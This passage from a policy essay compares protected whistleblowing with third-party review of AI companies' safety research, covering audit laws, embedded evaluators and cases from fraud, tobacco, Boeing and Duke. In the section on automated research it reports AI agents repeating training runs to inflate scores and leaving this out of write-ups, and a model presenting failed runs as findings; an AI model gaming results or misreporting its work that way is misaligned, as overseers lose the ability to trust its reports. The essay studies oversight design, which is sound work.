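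The public and the state see less than the auditor. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Under the engrossed bill, those officials can ask for access to the report, but the company can redact that version too, for example to protect trade secrets. A state investigator might therefore know that the auditor found a deviation but be unable to read the evidence.

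Only the attorney general can enforce the act. A company that skips the audit can face penalties, which Levi and colleagues put at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The act also protects covered employees who report violations and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

### External evaluation under the EU code

The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI emphasizes testing over compliance audits. Before releasing a model with systemic risk, a company that has signed the code must normally have qualified independent evaluators test it, as well as running its own tests. The company may skip the independent tests if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through a full assessment, or if it searched early but found no qualified evaluator. It must justify the exception in its report to the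 AI Office. After release, the company must generally give some outside evaluators free access to the model to look for risks that earlier tests missed. The exception for failed searches could become important, because there are few qualified evaluators and each company decides how hard to look for one.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Until recently, most outside testing took place shortly before release, on an almost finished model. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to be an embedded evaluator, but it is hard to dispute that a test at the end of development comes too late to prevent an earlier accident.

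METR tried a broader approach in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. In September, after details of the breach became public, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise on 12 September.

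The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came the same month. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the companies that signed it pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. That wording doesn't specify what the evaluators may see and publish, so companies could keep the pledge in very different ways.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. The METR team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, as Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. But it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access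 to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

The first large assessment showed how much the power to redact matters. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, studying how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing, staff numbers and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

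METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, say that the redactions affected important evidence, and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Readers therefore got an independent opinion from people who had seen the data, but they cannot check most of the reasoning or use the evidence to form their own view.

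### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misaligned behavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Goodfire, which specializes in interpretability, will monitor and debug training.

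The fourth project, by Transluce, comes closest to a direct review of internal safety research. Transluce staff will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating by models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in unusual detail. The team has six weeks, starting in early December. It can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read selected tests and a large number of transcripts. OpenAI approves the team's members and decides whether to grant further access, but Transluce can publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

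Transluce controls the text of its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and the agreement forbids Transluce from publishing results about models that exist only inside the company. If Transluce found that a test of an internal model was invalid, it could not tell the public, but it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full findings.

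Apollo Research has six people and four months for its project, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

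This rule limits what an employee can achieve by talking to an assessor. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo Research that a monitoring test was defective. The assessors could not publish the statement on its own, but they could use it to decide which logs to request. The conversation might not stay private, either. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that when an employee contacts the assessors without OpenAI's advance approval, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive discussion. An engineer who fears retaliation would therefore have good reason not to contact them.

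Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the program falls short of Altman's promise. He thinks it may well satisfy the White House accord, which shows how little the accord requires.

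The terms are still better than earlier ones because they let evaluators describe what the company withheld. In contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, outside testers needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything, and OpenAI treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Such a delay makes sense for a weakness that criminals could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a false safety claim, because customers and officials continue to rely on the claim in the meantime.

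### Independence, staff and time

Amodei compared the embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because a bank cannot expel its supervisor, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Gyges also points to METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and traces $10 million of METR's funding to a philanthropy whose main funders have invested in Anthropic.

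The point about access is the most serious, and it applies to every voluntary program. Gyges goes too far in concluding that METR was never meaningfully independent. By September, METR had said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and in November it questioned whether the company had recognized its own warning threshold. Those reviews show that METR will criticize a company that tolerates criticism, but nobody yet knows what would happen if a finding threatened an important release.

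Money creates a similar dependence. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments but does accept free use of the companies' models. Gyges objects that this usage is worth millions of dollars. An evaluator that refuses fees also has to rely on donors, and so may struggle to grow. OpenAI offers to pay its outside assessors and never makes payment depend on the result, but an assessor who hopes for another contract still has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay assessors. Illinois will charge large developers a shared fee to cover the cost of running its act. A similar fund could pay auditors, so that no company would pay its own reviewer directly.

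There are also too few reviewers. METR has about 35 employees, according to Gyges, and not all of them evaluate models. Its study of Anthropic's research took about 27 person-weeks to address one question. At that rate, studying six such questions a year at each of five companies would occupy about 16 people full-time. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Illinois will add demand for qualified auditors in 2028. If the number of qualified reviewers does not grow, companies may hire accounting and consulting firms that know how to check procedures but cannot tell whether a pathogen trial was sound.

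Finally, a careful review takes time, and a developer may not want to wait. METR published its verdict on Anthropic's mid-July models on 5 November, 16 weeks later. A developer that waits for a review could lose its lead over competitors, so it might release the model before the reviewers finish.

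## What insiders and auditors have found in other industries

Outside evaluators have worked inside AI companies for only a few months, and California has published no figures on employees' reports. Older industries offer better evidence on what insiders and auditors each catch. Researchers have studied thousands of corporate frauds, and a few well-documented cases involve safety research that a company got wrong or hid.

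### Who exposes corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004 and removed those that involved smaller companies or looked frivolous. For each remaining case, they read about 800 news articles to find out who first exposed the alleged fraud, which was not always the person the press had credited. For Enron, for example, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee the media called the whistleblower.

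Someone other than the company's board or management first exposed the fraud in 152 of the cases. Employees exposed 17 percent of these frauds, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5 percent, and journalists and industry regulators exposed 13 percent each. Auditors exposed 10.5 percent and the Securities and Exchange Commission about 7 percent.

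Auditors and employees both suffered professionally for exposing fraud. Half of the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost that client within about a year, compared with roughly 15 percent when someone else exposed it. Among employees whose names became public, 82 percent said the company had dismissed them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties.

The study also compares fraud detection before and after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. A new auditing standard in October 2002 gave auditors more responsibility for detecting fraud, and their share of detections rose from 6 to 24 percent. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the employee protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had any effect, but the act had been in force for only about two years when their sample ended, so this is weak evidence against whistleblower protection. The rise in auditors' share is better evidence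 that auditors detect more fraud when doing so is part of their job.

Insiders have a larger role in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026). The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, asked fraud investigators to describe the largest case they had investigated since January 2024, and received 2,402 usable answers. Tips exposed 43 percent of the frauds, while external audits exposed about 2 percent. But employees supplied only 55 percent of the tips, and many of the others came from customers and vendors. Employees' tips therefore exposed roughly a quarter of the frauds, which is closer than 43 percent to the 17 percent in the older study.

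The 2 percent figure is not a fair test of outside auditors, even though they checked the accounts of 83 percent of the organizations. Ninety percent of the cases involved the theft or misuse of assets, with a median loss of $100,000, and an auditor who checks whether a large company's accounts are broadly accurate is not looking for sums that small. Outside auditors also made up only 2 percent of survey respondents, so the survey may have missed some of the frauds they found.

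Organizations that used surprise audits typically caught a fraud after 8 months, compared with 16 months at those that did not. Better-run organizations may be more likely to use surprise audits, so the audits may not explain the whole difference.

### What happens to reports inside companies

Most employees report a problem internally first, and these reports rarely become public. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, obtained data on nearly two million such reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded American firms. The data came from NAVEX Global, which runs reporting systems for other companies. About 55 percent of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, 8 percent workplace safety, and less than 1 percent accounting.

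Companies that received more reports later faced fewer material lawsuits and lower government fines. In a 2018 draft of the study, summarized in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), a one-standard-deviation increase in use of the internal reporting system was associated with 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4 percent less paid in settlements. The researchers attribute this to managers using the reports to fix problems before they reach court.

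The study cannot prove this, because a company whose managers listen to staff may both attract more reports and commit fewer offenses. Still, the result counts against the common fear that a busy reporting channel means a company is badly run. If an AI developer's anonymous channel receives no reports, that does not prove its tests are sound.

Insiders also help after an investigation has begun. ASU News' *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017) describes a study of enforcement actions, 148 of which involved whistleblowers. The whistleblower provided the original tip in only 13 of those cases. In the rest, insiders contributed in other ways, often by helping a regulator who was already investigating.

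### Why these figures say little about bad science

All of these studies count only problems that somebody reported or discovered. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that only about one-third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. The estimate relies on the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal, which brought unusually close scrutiny to its former clients. The paper compares how many frauds then emerged at those companies and at others. Nobody knows whether employees would account for the same share of detections if the hidden two-thirds were exposed.

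A faulty experiment is also harder to recognize than fraud. A bookkeeper who finds an invoice for goods that never arrived knows it probably means fraud. The engineer who finds truncated answers in a pathogen trial has to work out whether they changed the result, and colleagues may reasonably disagree. ACFE also found that 84 percent of people who committed fraud had shown at least one behavioral warning sign. Someone who makes an honest error has nothing to hide, so they show no such signs.

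The studies are therefore most useful as evidence about falsified or deliberately omitted results, which resemble fraud. They give no detection rate for honest errors in safety research, for which the best evidence is individual cases.

### Theranos

Theranos was a Californian company that promised to run medical tests on a few drops of blood. In 2014 a young employee, Tyler Shultz, emailed its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, about failed quality-control checks in the company's laboratory. According to Dark Daily (2022), a news service for clinical laboratories, Theranos's president replied by belittling Shultz's grasp of mathematics and laboratory science. Shultz resigned.

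Tyler Shultz had unusually good access to the board because his grandfather, the former US secretary of state George Shultz, was a Theranos director. He warned his grandfather (Longreads, 2016), but the warning strained their relationship and did not change the company's course. SB 53 relies partly on directors to act on employees' reports, and a director may trust the chief executive more than the person reporting, as this case illustrates.

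Shultz also complained anonymously to New York officials who ran a proficiency-testing program, in which an outside body sends samples to a laboratory and checks its results. The program works only if the laboratory tests those samples the same way it tests patients' blood, and Theranos had both ordinary commercial analyzers and its own device, the Edison. The Wall Street Journal's *Hot Startup Theranos Has Struggled With Its Blood-Test Technology*, the 2015 article that made the problems public, reported that an employee had accused the company of withholding test results that cast doubt on the Edison's precision. Shultz was a key source for the newspaper, and Theranos responded with legal threats.

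Fortune (2016) notes that a federal inspection of the laboratory in December 2013 had already found violations, though less serious ones. In September 2015 another former laboratory worker, Erika Cheung, sent a complaint to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that regulates clinical laboratories. CMS called its next inspection a "recertification and complaint survey", meaning that it combined a routine check with a complaint investigation. The inspectors finished their work at the laboratory on 20 November.

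The agency then moved quickly. In January 2016 it told Theranos that its practices posed "immediate jeopardy to patient safety" and gave it ten days to respond (Fortune, 2016). *Theranos May Have Run Blood Tests Despite Problems With Quality* (Groden, 2016) cited the inspection report's finding that 81 patients had received blood results without adequate quality control over six months. In March the agency rejected the company's proposed corrections (Dark Daily, 2016). In July it revoked the laboratory's certificate and barred Holmes from owning or operating a laboratory for two years. These sanctions came ten months after Cheung's complaint and more than two years after Shultz's email.

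The inspectors confirmed only some of what insiders had alleged. Theranos pointed out that the agency had made no findings on claims that the company had cheated in proficiency tests or hidden the laboratory that held its own devices. But the failures the inspectors did confirm were enough to close the laboratory, because federal law sets quality control standards for clinical laboratories and lets the agency shut down one that falls short. No American law sets comparable standards for an AI company's safety tests.

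### Tobacco research

In the early 1980s, Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele ran a laboratory at the cigarette company Philip Morris in Richmond, Virginia. They found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to give themselves nicotine, a standard sign that a drug can be addictive. A scientific journal accepted their paper in 1983, but the company made them withdraw it and closed the laboratory the following year. The company suppressed sound research because the result was unwelcome, and confidentiality agreements kept both men from discussing it.

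DeNoble testified to a House subcommittee in April 1994, after its chairman persuaded Philip Morris to release him from his agreement. Two weeks earlier, the heads of seven tobacco companies had sworn before the same subcommittee that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

Jeffrey Wigand, the head of research at Brown & Williamson, another cigarette company, lost his job in 1993. He secretly advised the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and he alleged that a company lawyer had cut discussion of safer cigarettes from the minutes of a scientific meeting. The company sued him for breaking his confidentiality agreement. The broadcaster CBS held back an interview with him until February 1996 because it feared a lawsuit. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for Brown & Williamson, copied thousands of pages of the company's internal papers, which reached journalists and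 a university researcher in 1994. The papers were probably more valuable to the public than any single witness, because the company could attack a former employee's motives but could not easily disown its own memos.

The authorities were slow mainly because none had clear power over cigarettes. The FDA claimed that power in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had never granted it. Congress did so in 2009, 26 years after DeNoble and Mele withdrew their paper. Meanwhile, states sued the industry and won a settlement of about $206 billion in 1998, and a federal judge found in 2006 that the companies had deceived the public for decades about smoking and addiction. These lawsuits did much of what a regulator might have done, and California's suit against OpenAI may do the same now.

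The tobacco industry also had something that looked like independent review. In 1954 the companies promised in newspaper advertisements to pay for research into smoking and health, and they set up a committee with outside scientists as advisers. Some of the research it funded was respectable, but the industry controlled the money, and its lawyers chose some of the projects. The committee shows why it matters who pays a reviewer. The California expert panel drew partly on the history of consumer products when it called for independent assessment (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*).

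Outside researchers, not insiders, first proved that smoking kills. They had followed large groups of smokers and non-smokers, and the US surgeon general relied on such studies in 1964 when he concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. DeNoble, Wigand and Williams mostly added proof of what the companies knew. Outsiders could study cigarettes because anybody could buy them, but they cannot do the same with an AI model that a company uses only internally.

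### The Boeing 737 MAX

Unlike cigarettes, the Boeing 737 MAX went through formal safety review before anyone could buy it. Boeing had added software called MCAS that could automatically push the airliner's nose down. In an early safety analysis, Boeing wrote that MCAS could move part of the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. After flight tests, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but engineers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relied on an analysis that still had the old figure. MCAS also took its readings from a single sensor, so a fault in that sensor could trigger it.

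Several people at Boeing had seen signs of trouble. In a 2012 simulator session, a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and described the result as catastrophic. Official guidance assumed pilots would react within about four seconds. In 2015 an engineer emailed colleagues to ask whether the aircraft was vulnerable to a single sensor failure.

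A House committee that investigated the aircraft found in 2020 that Boeing had not given the FAA the crucial simulator result. Four of the employees who knew about it were authorized representatives, Boeing staff whose job was to check the company's work on the FAA's behalf. The FAA delegates much of its review to such people because it lacks the staff to do it all.

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. In December, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life if nobody fixed the software. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157, and regulators around the world then grounded the fleet. U.S. airlines could not fly the MAX again until late 2020.

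The best-known warning from inside Boeing before the crashes came in June 2018, when Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory, urged the head of the 737 program to halt production because exhausted workers were making mistakes. He later took his concerns to the chief executive and the board. Investigators attributed the crashes mainly to MCAS and the failures around it, so Pierson's warning did not identify the flaw. The people who had noticed parts of the flaw treated them as engineering questions, and none is known to have taken them to the FAA before the first crash.

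Stronger protection might not have changed that, because an employee has to recognize a danger before reporting it. Each of the Boeing employees saw one part of the problem: a slow reaction, a single sensor or a changed limit. A reviewer with access to all three could have connected them, but only by asking for the latest version of the software and the raw simulator results.

The comparison with AI is limited because, unlike Boeing's representatives, METR's staff at Anthropic do not work for the company they assess, and because aviation has detailed technical standards that AI lacks. The outdated figure is the closer parallel, since AI companies also change models and safeguards after a review.

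### How universities investigate research misconduct

The American procedure for research misconduct is the closest existing model of a report that triggers scientific review. It applies to institutions that receive federal health research money, and it defines misconduct as fabricating data, falsifying results or plagiarizing. The federal Office of Research Integrity oversees how institutions handle allegations.

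When a student or colleague makes a credible allegation, the institution first holds an inquiry to decide whether a full investigation is justified. It must secure the original data and notebooks before or when it tells the accused researcher, so that the evidence is harder to alter. People with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest then examine the records and interview witnesses. Rules that took full effect in January 2026 normally allow 90 days for the inquiry and 180 for the investigation, though either can take longer. The federal office reviews the outcome and can make its own finding.

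This procedure would cover some of the flaws in the pathogen trial. Falsification includes leaving out data in a way that makes the published record of the research inaccurate, so it would cover the company's decision to describe only two of its three runs. It would not cover the truncated answers, because the rules exclude honest error and differences of opinion. A scientific journal can correct or retract a paper for such errors without blaming anyone, but an AI company's safety report has no journal to do this.

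People who report scientific misconduct also suffer for it. In a survey of whistleblowers published for a federal office in 1995, more than two-thirds said they had experienced at least one negative consequence, though most said they would report misconduct again. The survey was small and is now old, and it left out people who had stayed silent.

A case at Duke University shows that an expert review can fail even after a good warning. In 2008 Bradford Perez, a medical student, concluded that cancer researcher Anil Potti's laboratory was using unreliable methods to predict which drugs would help a patient. He told university administrators, who discouraged him from taking the matter further. Duke was already using the predictions to choose treatments in clinical trials.

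Two outside statisticians, Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, independently found serious errors by reconstructing the analysis from published data. Duke suspended the trials in 2009 and asked two external experts to review the method. The experts endorsed it, and the trials resumed in early 2010. But they had relied on data the laboratory supplied, and Duke had not given them Baggerly's latest criticism. The trials stopped for good only after a trade newsletter reported in July 2010 that Potti had falsely claimed to be a Rhodes scholar. In 2015, seven years after Perez's warning, the Office of Research Integrity found that Potti had used false data.

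The rule on securing original records might have exposed the false data sooner. But until 2010 Duke treated the dispute as a scientific disagreement, not an allegation of misconduct, so the rule did not apply.

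## Whether protected disclosures can replace third-party review

At Theranos, Philip Morris and Duke University, people inside the organization knew about a problem long before any official acted. A government might conclude that better protection for such insiders would make outside reviewers unnecessary. California came close to this position when its legislature dropped third-party audits from SB 53 but kept the protection for employees.

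### The case for replacement

The researcher who ran the pathogen trial knows which runs the company discarded, which software it used and which colleagues had doubts. An outside reviewer has to work out which files to ask for. Writing to the attorney general might take an employee an afternoon, while METR needed about 27 person-weeks to answer one question about Anthropic's research.

Disclosure also shows outsiders less confidential material than third-party review does. An employee can describe the fault and attach one log, and officials need not look at anything else unless the report gives them a reason to. A review team reads much more, including material on models that have no flaw. A company with sound research can also release its models on schedule, because it doesn't have to wait for a reviewer's verdict.

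Deterrence may be the best argument for protected disclosures. Reviewers usually come on a known date and examine agreed topics, but a manager who wants to leave a bad run out of a report cannot know which member of the team might write to the state. The risk of exposure therefore applies to every claim the company makes. If deterrence works, most false claims are never made, so a small number of disclosures does not mean the law has failed.

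For a disclosure to do the work of a review, however, five things have to be true of the same flaw:

1. A person whom the law protects sees it.
2. That person recognizes it as a flaw, and the law covers it.
3. They report it.
4. Whoever receives the report can judge it.
5. The company corrects the claim before making the decision that relies on it.

These conditions matter less for deliberate falsehoods, because the possibility of exposure may be enough to deter a manager. Deterrence does much less to prevent honest errors, because nobody decides to make them.

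### Seeing the flaw

Employees can only report errors they have noticed. They are more likely to notice errors when the person who writes the test software also reads its output, but as AI agents take over the work and produce more research, people read less of it.

In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) describe how quickly unreviewed research can pile up. The two Purdue University researchers told groups of ordinary coding agents to make progress in several scientific fields and gave them no ideas. Within the first day of one run, the agents had written more notes than the pair could read in a week. After a few weeks, the researchers estimated that a full review would take months. They had found no major scientific error in the part they checked, so the work may well be good, but they could not vouch for the rest. Their agents did mostly theoretical research,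 but a safety team that used agents in the same way could easily build up a similar backlog.

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested how far such work can be trusted by giving six models 11 realistic tasks drawn from its own work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). One error closely resembled the fault in the pathogen trial. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra allowed the tested models too little text in a pilot experiment, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. In a dangerous-capability test, the same mistake would make a model look safer than it was.

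The two best models in October met, on average, 65 percent of the requirements that Epoch AI sets for its employees, but Hong and colleagues write that the group would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a human had submitted it. Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models, including the two that lead the group's index of AI capabilities, met the employee standard.

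AI agents can also leave out unwelcome facts. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a better training method. Both struggled and repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Their transcripts show that they had identified this as a way to inflate the result. One model's write-up mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and the other's omitted them. A company that published such a write-up without reading the transcripts would omit important evidence even though no employee had decided to.

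Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute think such errors will become harder to spot. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this could happen even if no agent is trying to sabotage the research. Training models on human approval tends to remove the mistakes that people notice and leave the ones they miss. Agents also make mistakes that a human reviewer would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to a model that it is being tested. Many agents share the same weights and training data, so they may repeat one another's errors. The volume of their work also puts pressure on reviewers.

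The best reply is that some safety research does not need a human to judge every result. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents that trained models to be less deceptive, less prone to flattery or harder to trick into harmful answers. Each fix was judged by its scores on benchmarks chosen in advance. The agents' best methods beat the initial ideas of 28 experienced human researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop one. An employee who checks the benchmark carefully can then rely on its scores to judge many fixes.

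This works for problems that researchers already know how to measure, but it does not show whether a good score on an honesty benchmark means that a much more capable model will be honest in use. It also relies entirely on the benchmark, so a fault in the benchmark's software would affect every fix that the agents tested with it. For research that depends on judgment, fewer employees will probably see a given flaw, and stronger protection against retaliation won't change that.

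### Recognizing it, and having the law cover it

People who read a flawed study often miss the flaw. Gusev and Bernal Neira summarize controlled trials in which expert reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted in a manuscript, and training helped little. These figures suggest that employees could also miss flaws, though we can't use them to estimate how many, because an employee who worked on a study knows far more about it than a journal's reviewer.

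Mistakes are also so common that finding one is weak evidence that a study's conclusion is wrong. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI system to check 2,500 peer-reviewed papers from two leading AI conferences and a journal, and found an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. Over half were in mathematics or formulas. A safety researcher who discovers an error must therefore decide whether it affects the conclusion, perhaps without access to the other evidence the company relied on.

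Some flaws arise only when studies are combined. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is not secretly pursuing its own goals. Every paper is sound, but all ten rest on the same theory of how models behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten fail together, so a company that counts them as independent evidence will be far too confident. Each researcher sees only a good paper with a reasonable assumption. The mistake is in the final assessment, which only a few managers may have read in full.

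Such a mistake is also hard to treat as a legal violation, because nobody skipped a test or misstated a number. In the California expert panel's report, Bommasani and colleagues noted that even a clear breach of a company's safety policy might violate no existing law. SB 53 has since closed much of that gap for large developers by requiring them to follow their published frameworks, but it does not cover most honest errors.

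Legislators could protect more disclosures. The federal bill would protect some reports of danger without applying SB 53's casualty threshold, and the AI Act already requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art. Broader coverage would help the engineer who has found the truncated answers and knows that they matter, but it would not help anyone who read the trial's report without noticing the problem.

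### Reporting it

Employees who recognize a flaw may keep quiet for reasons besides fear of dismissal. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) cites research finding that people behave more dishonestly in groups when the whole group stands to gain. It suggests that a model release or a rise in the company's value could have this effect on staff. Much of their pay is in shares, so a report that delays a release may cost the reporter's friends money too. Some may also expect a colleague to report the problem.

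Advocates of disclosure can answer that companies with good reporting channels do receive reports, as data on nearly two million internal reports at American firms show. Only one of the people who know about a flaw has to come forward, but this advantage shrinks if they all have the same reason to stay silent.

### Finding a recipient who can judge it

California's attorney general is still building the expertise to judge technical claims and, unlike the EU's AI Office, cannot order a model evaluation. A research manager inside the company can judge the science but may also want the release to go ahead. Judging such claims is getting harder even for specialists. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

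This objection is weaker for reports of misconduct, because an investigator does not need to understand virology to see that a company ran three trials but described only two.

### Correcting it in time

A correct report can reach a competent official after the company has acted on the claim. SB 53 does not require a company to wait for the outcome of an investigation. ARI, the advocacy group that considers SB 53 too weak to be a national standard, says the act also does not require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk, even one the company has found in a model already in use.

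Late corrections are usually tolerable in science. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted that light travels through an invisible substance called the ether and abandoned the idea because of later experiments and theory. The physicists lost time, but an overconfident safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error, and the harm might be impossible to undo.

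A company can reverse many release decisions. If it runs a model on its own servers, it can withdraw the model or tighten its safeguards, so a correction that arrives two months late still protects later customers. In other cases only an early correction prevents the harm, because a company cannot recall a model whose weights it has published or undo what an agent has already done on somebody else's systems.

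### An example with invented figures

Suppose a developer makes 200 safety claims a year and 20 of them contain a serious flaw. The probabilities below are invented, and each assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. There is a 0.7 chance that a protected person sees a given flaw, a 0.6 chance that they recognize it and the law covers it, a 0.4 chance that somebody reports it, a 0.5 chance that the recipient judges it correctly, and a 0.5 chance that the correction comes in time.

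0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.042

No single step looks hopeless, but disclosure corrects only about 4 percent of the flaws in time, or fewer than one of the 20. Protection against retaliation mainly affects the third step, reporting. Even a law that made reporting certain would raise that share only to 10.5 percent, because the other four steps would still fail as often.

The figure of 0.4 for reporting could describe five insiders who each have a 0.1 chance of coming forward. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 0.41. But suppose the mood at the company is so bad 80 percent of the time that nobody dares to speak, and that the rest of the time each insider independently has a 0.5 chance of reporting. Each insider's average chance is still 0.1, but the chance of at least one report falls to 0.19, and disclosure then corrects only 2 percent of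 flaws in time.

Now suppose that outside reviewers examine a random 10 percent of the claims and catch 60 percent of the flaws in them. They find 6 percent of all flaws. With the same even chance of a timely correction, random review corrects 3 percent, compared with 4 percent for insider reports. Insiders report far more of the flaws in this example, about 17 percent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4), but most of their advantage disappears because half of the recipients misjudge the report.

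A tip can direct the reviewers to a flawed claim. Suppose they examine every claim that an employee reports, as well as their random sample, and confirm 90 percent of the real flaws that employees report. The assumed rate is high because an employee who writes "the software cuts off long answers" has already done the hardest part of the search.

| Arrangement | Flaws confirmed | Flaws corrected in time |
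|---|---|---|
| Disclosure alone | 8% | 4% |
| Random review alone | 6% | 3% |
| Both, working separately | 14% | 7% |
| Each report directs a review | 20% | 10% |
| The same, and the company's decision waits for the reviewers' answer to the report | 20% | 16% |

If waiting raises the chance of a timely correction to 0.9 for flaws that employees report, as assumed in the last row, the combination does about four times as well as disclosure alone. It also uses reviewers efficiently. If two out of three reports are mistaken, staff make about 10 reports a year, and reviewing them uncovers about three flaws. The random sample takes 20 reviews to uncover about one.

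These results change when AI writes the research. Suppose humans see only 20 percent of the flaws, and only one person sees each of those. With the other numbers unchanged, disclosure corrects 0.3 percent of all flaws in time. Employees report only about 1 percent of the flaws, so directing reviewers with tips barely helps, and nearly everything the reviewers find comes from the random sample. If agents produced ten times as many claims and the number of reviewers stayed the same, reviewers could examine only 1 percent of the claims and would find 0.6 percent of the flaws.

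### The same five questions for reviewers

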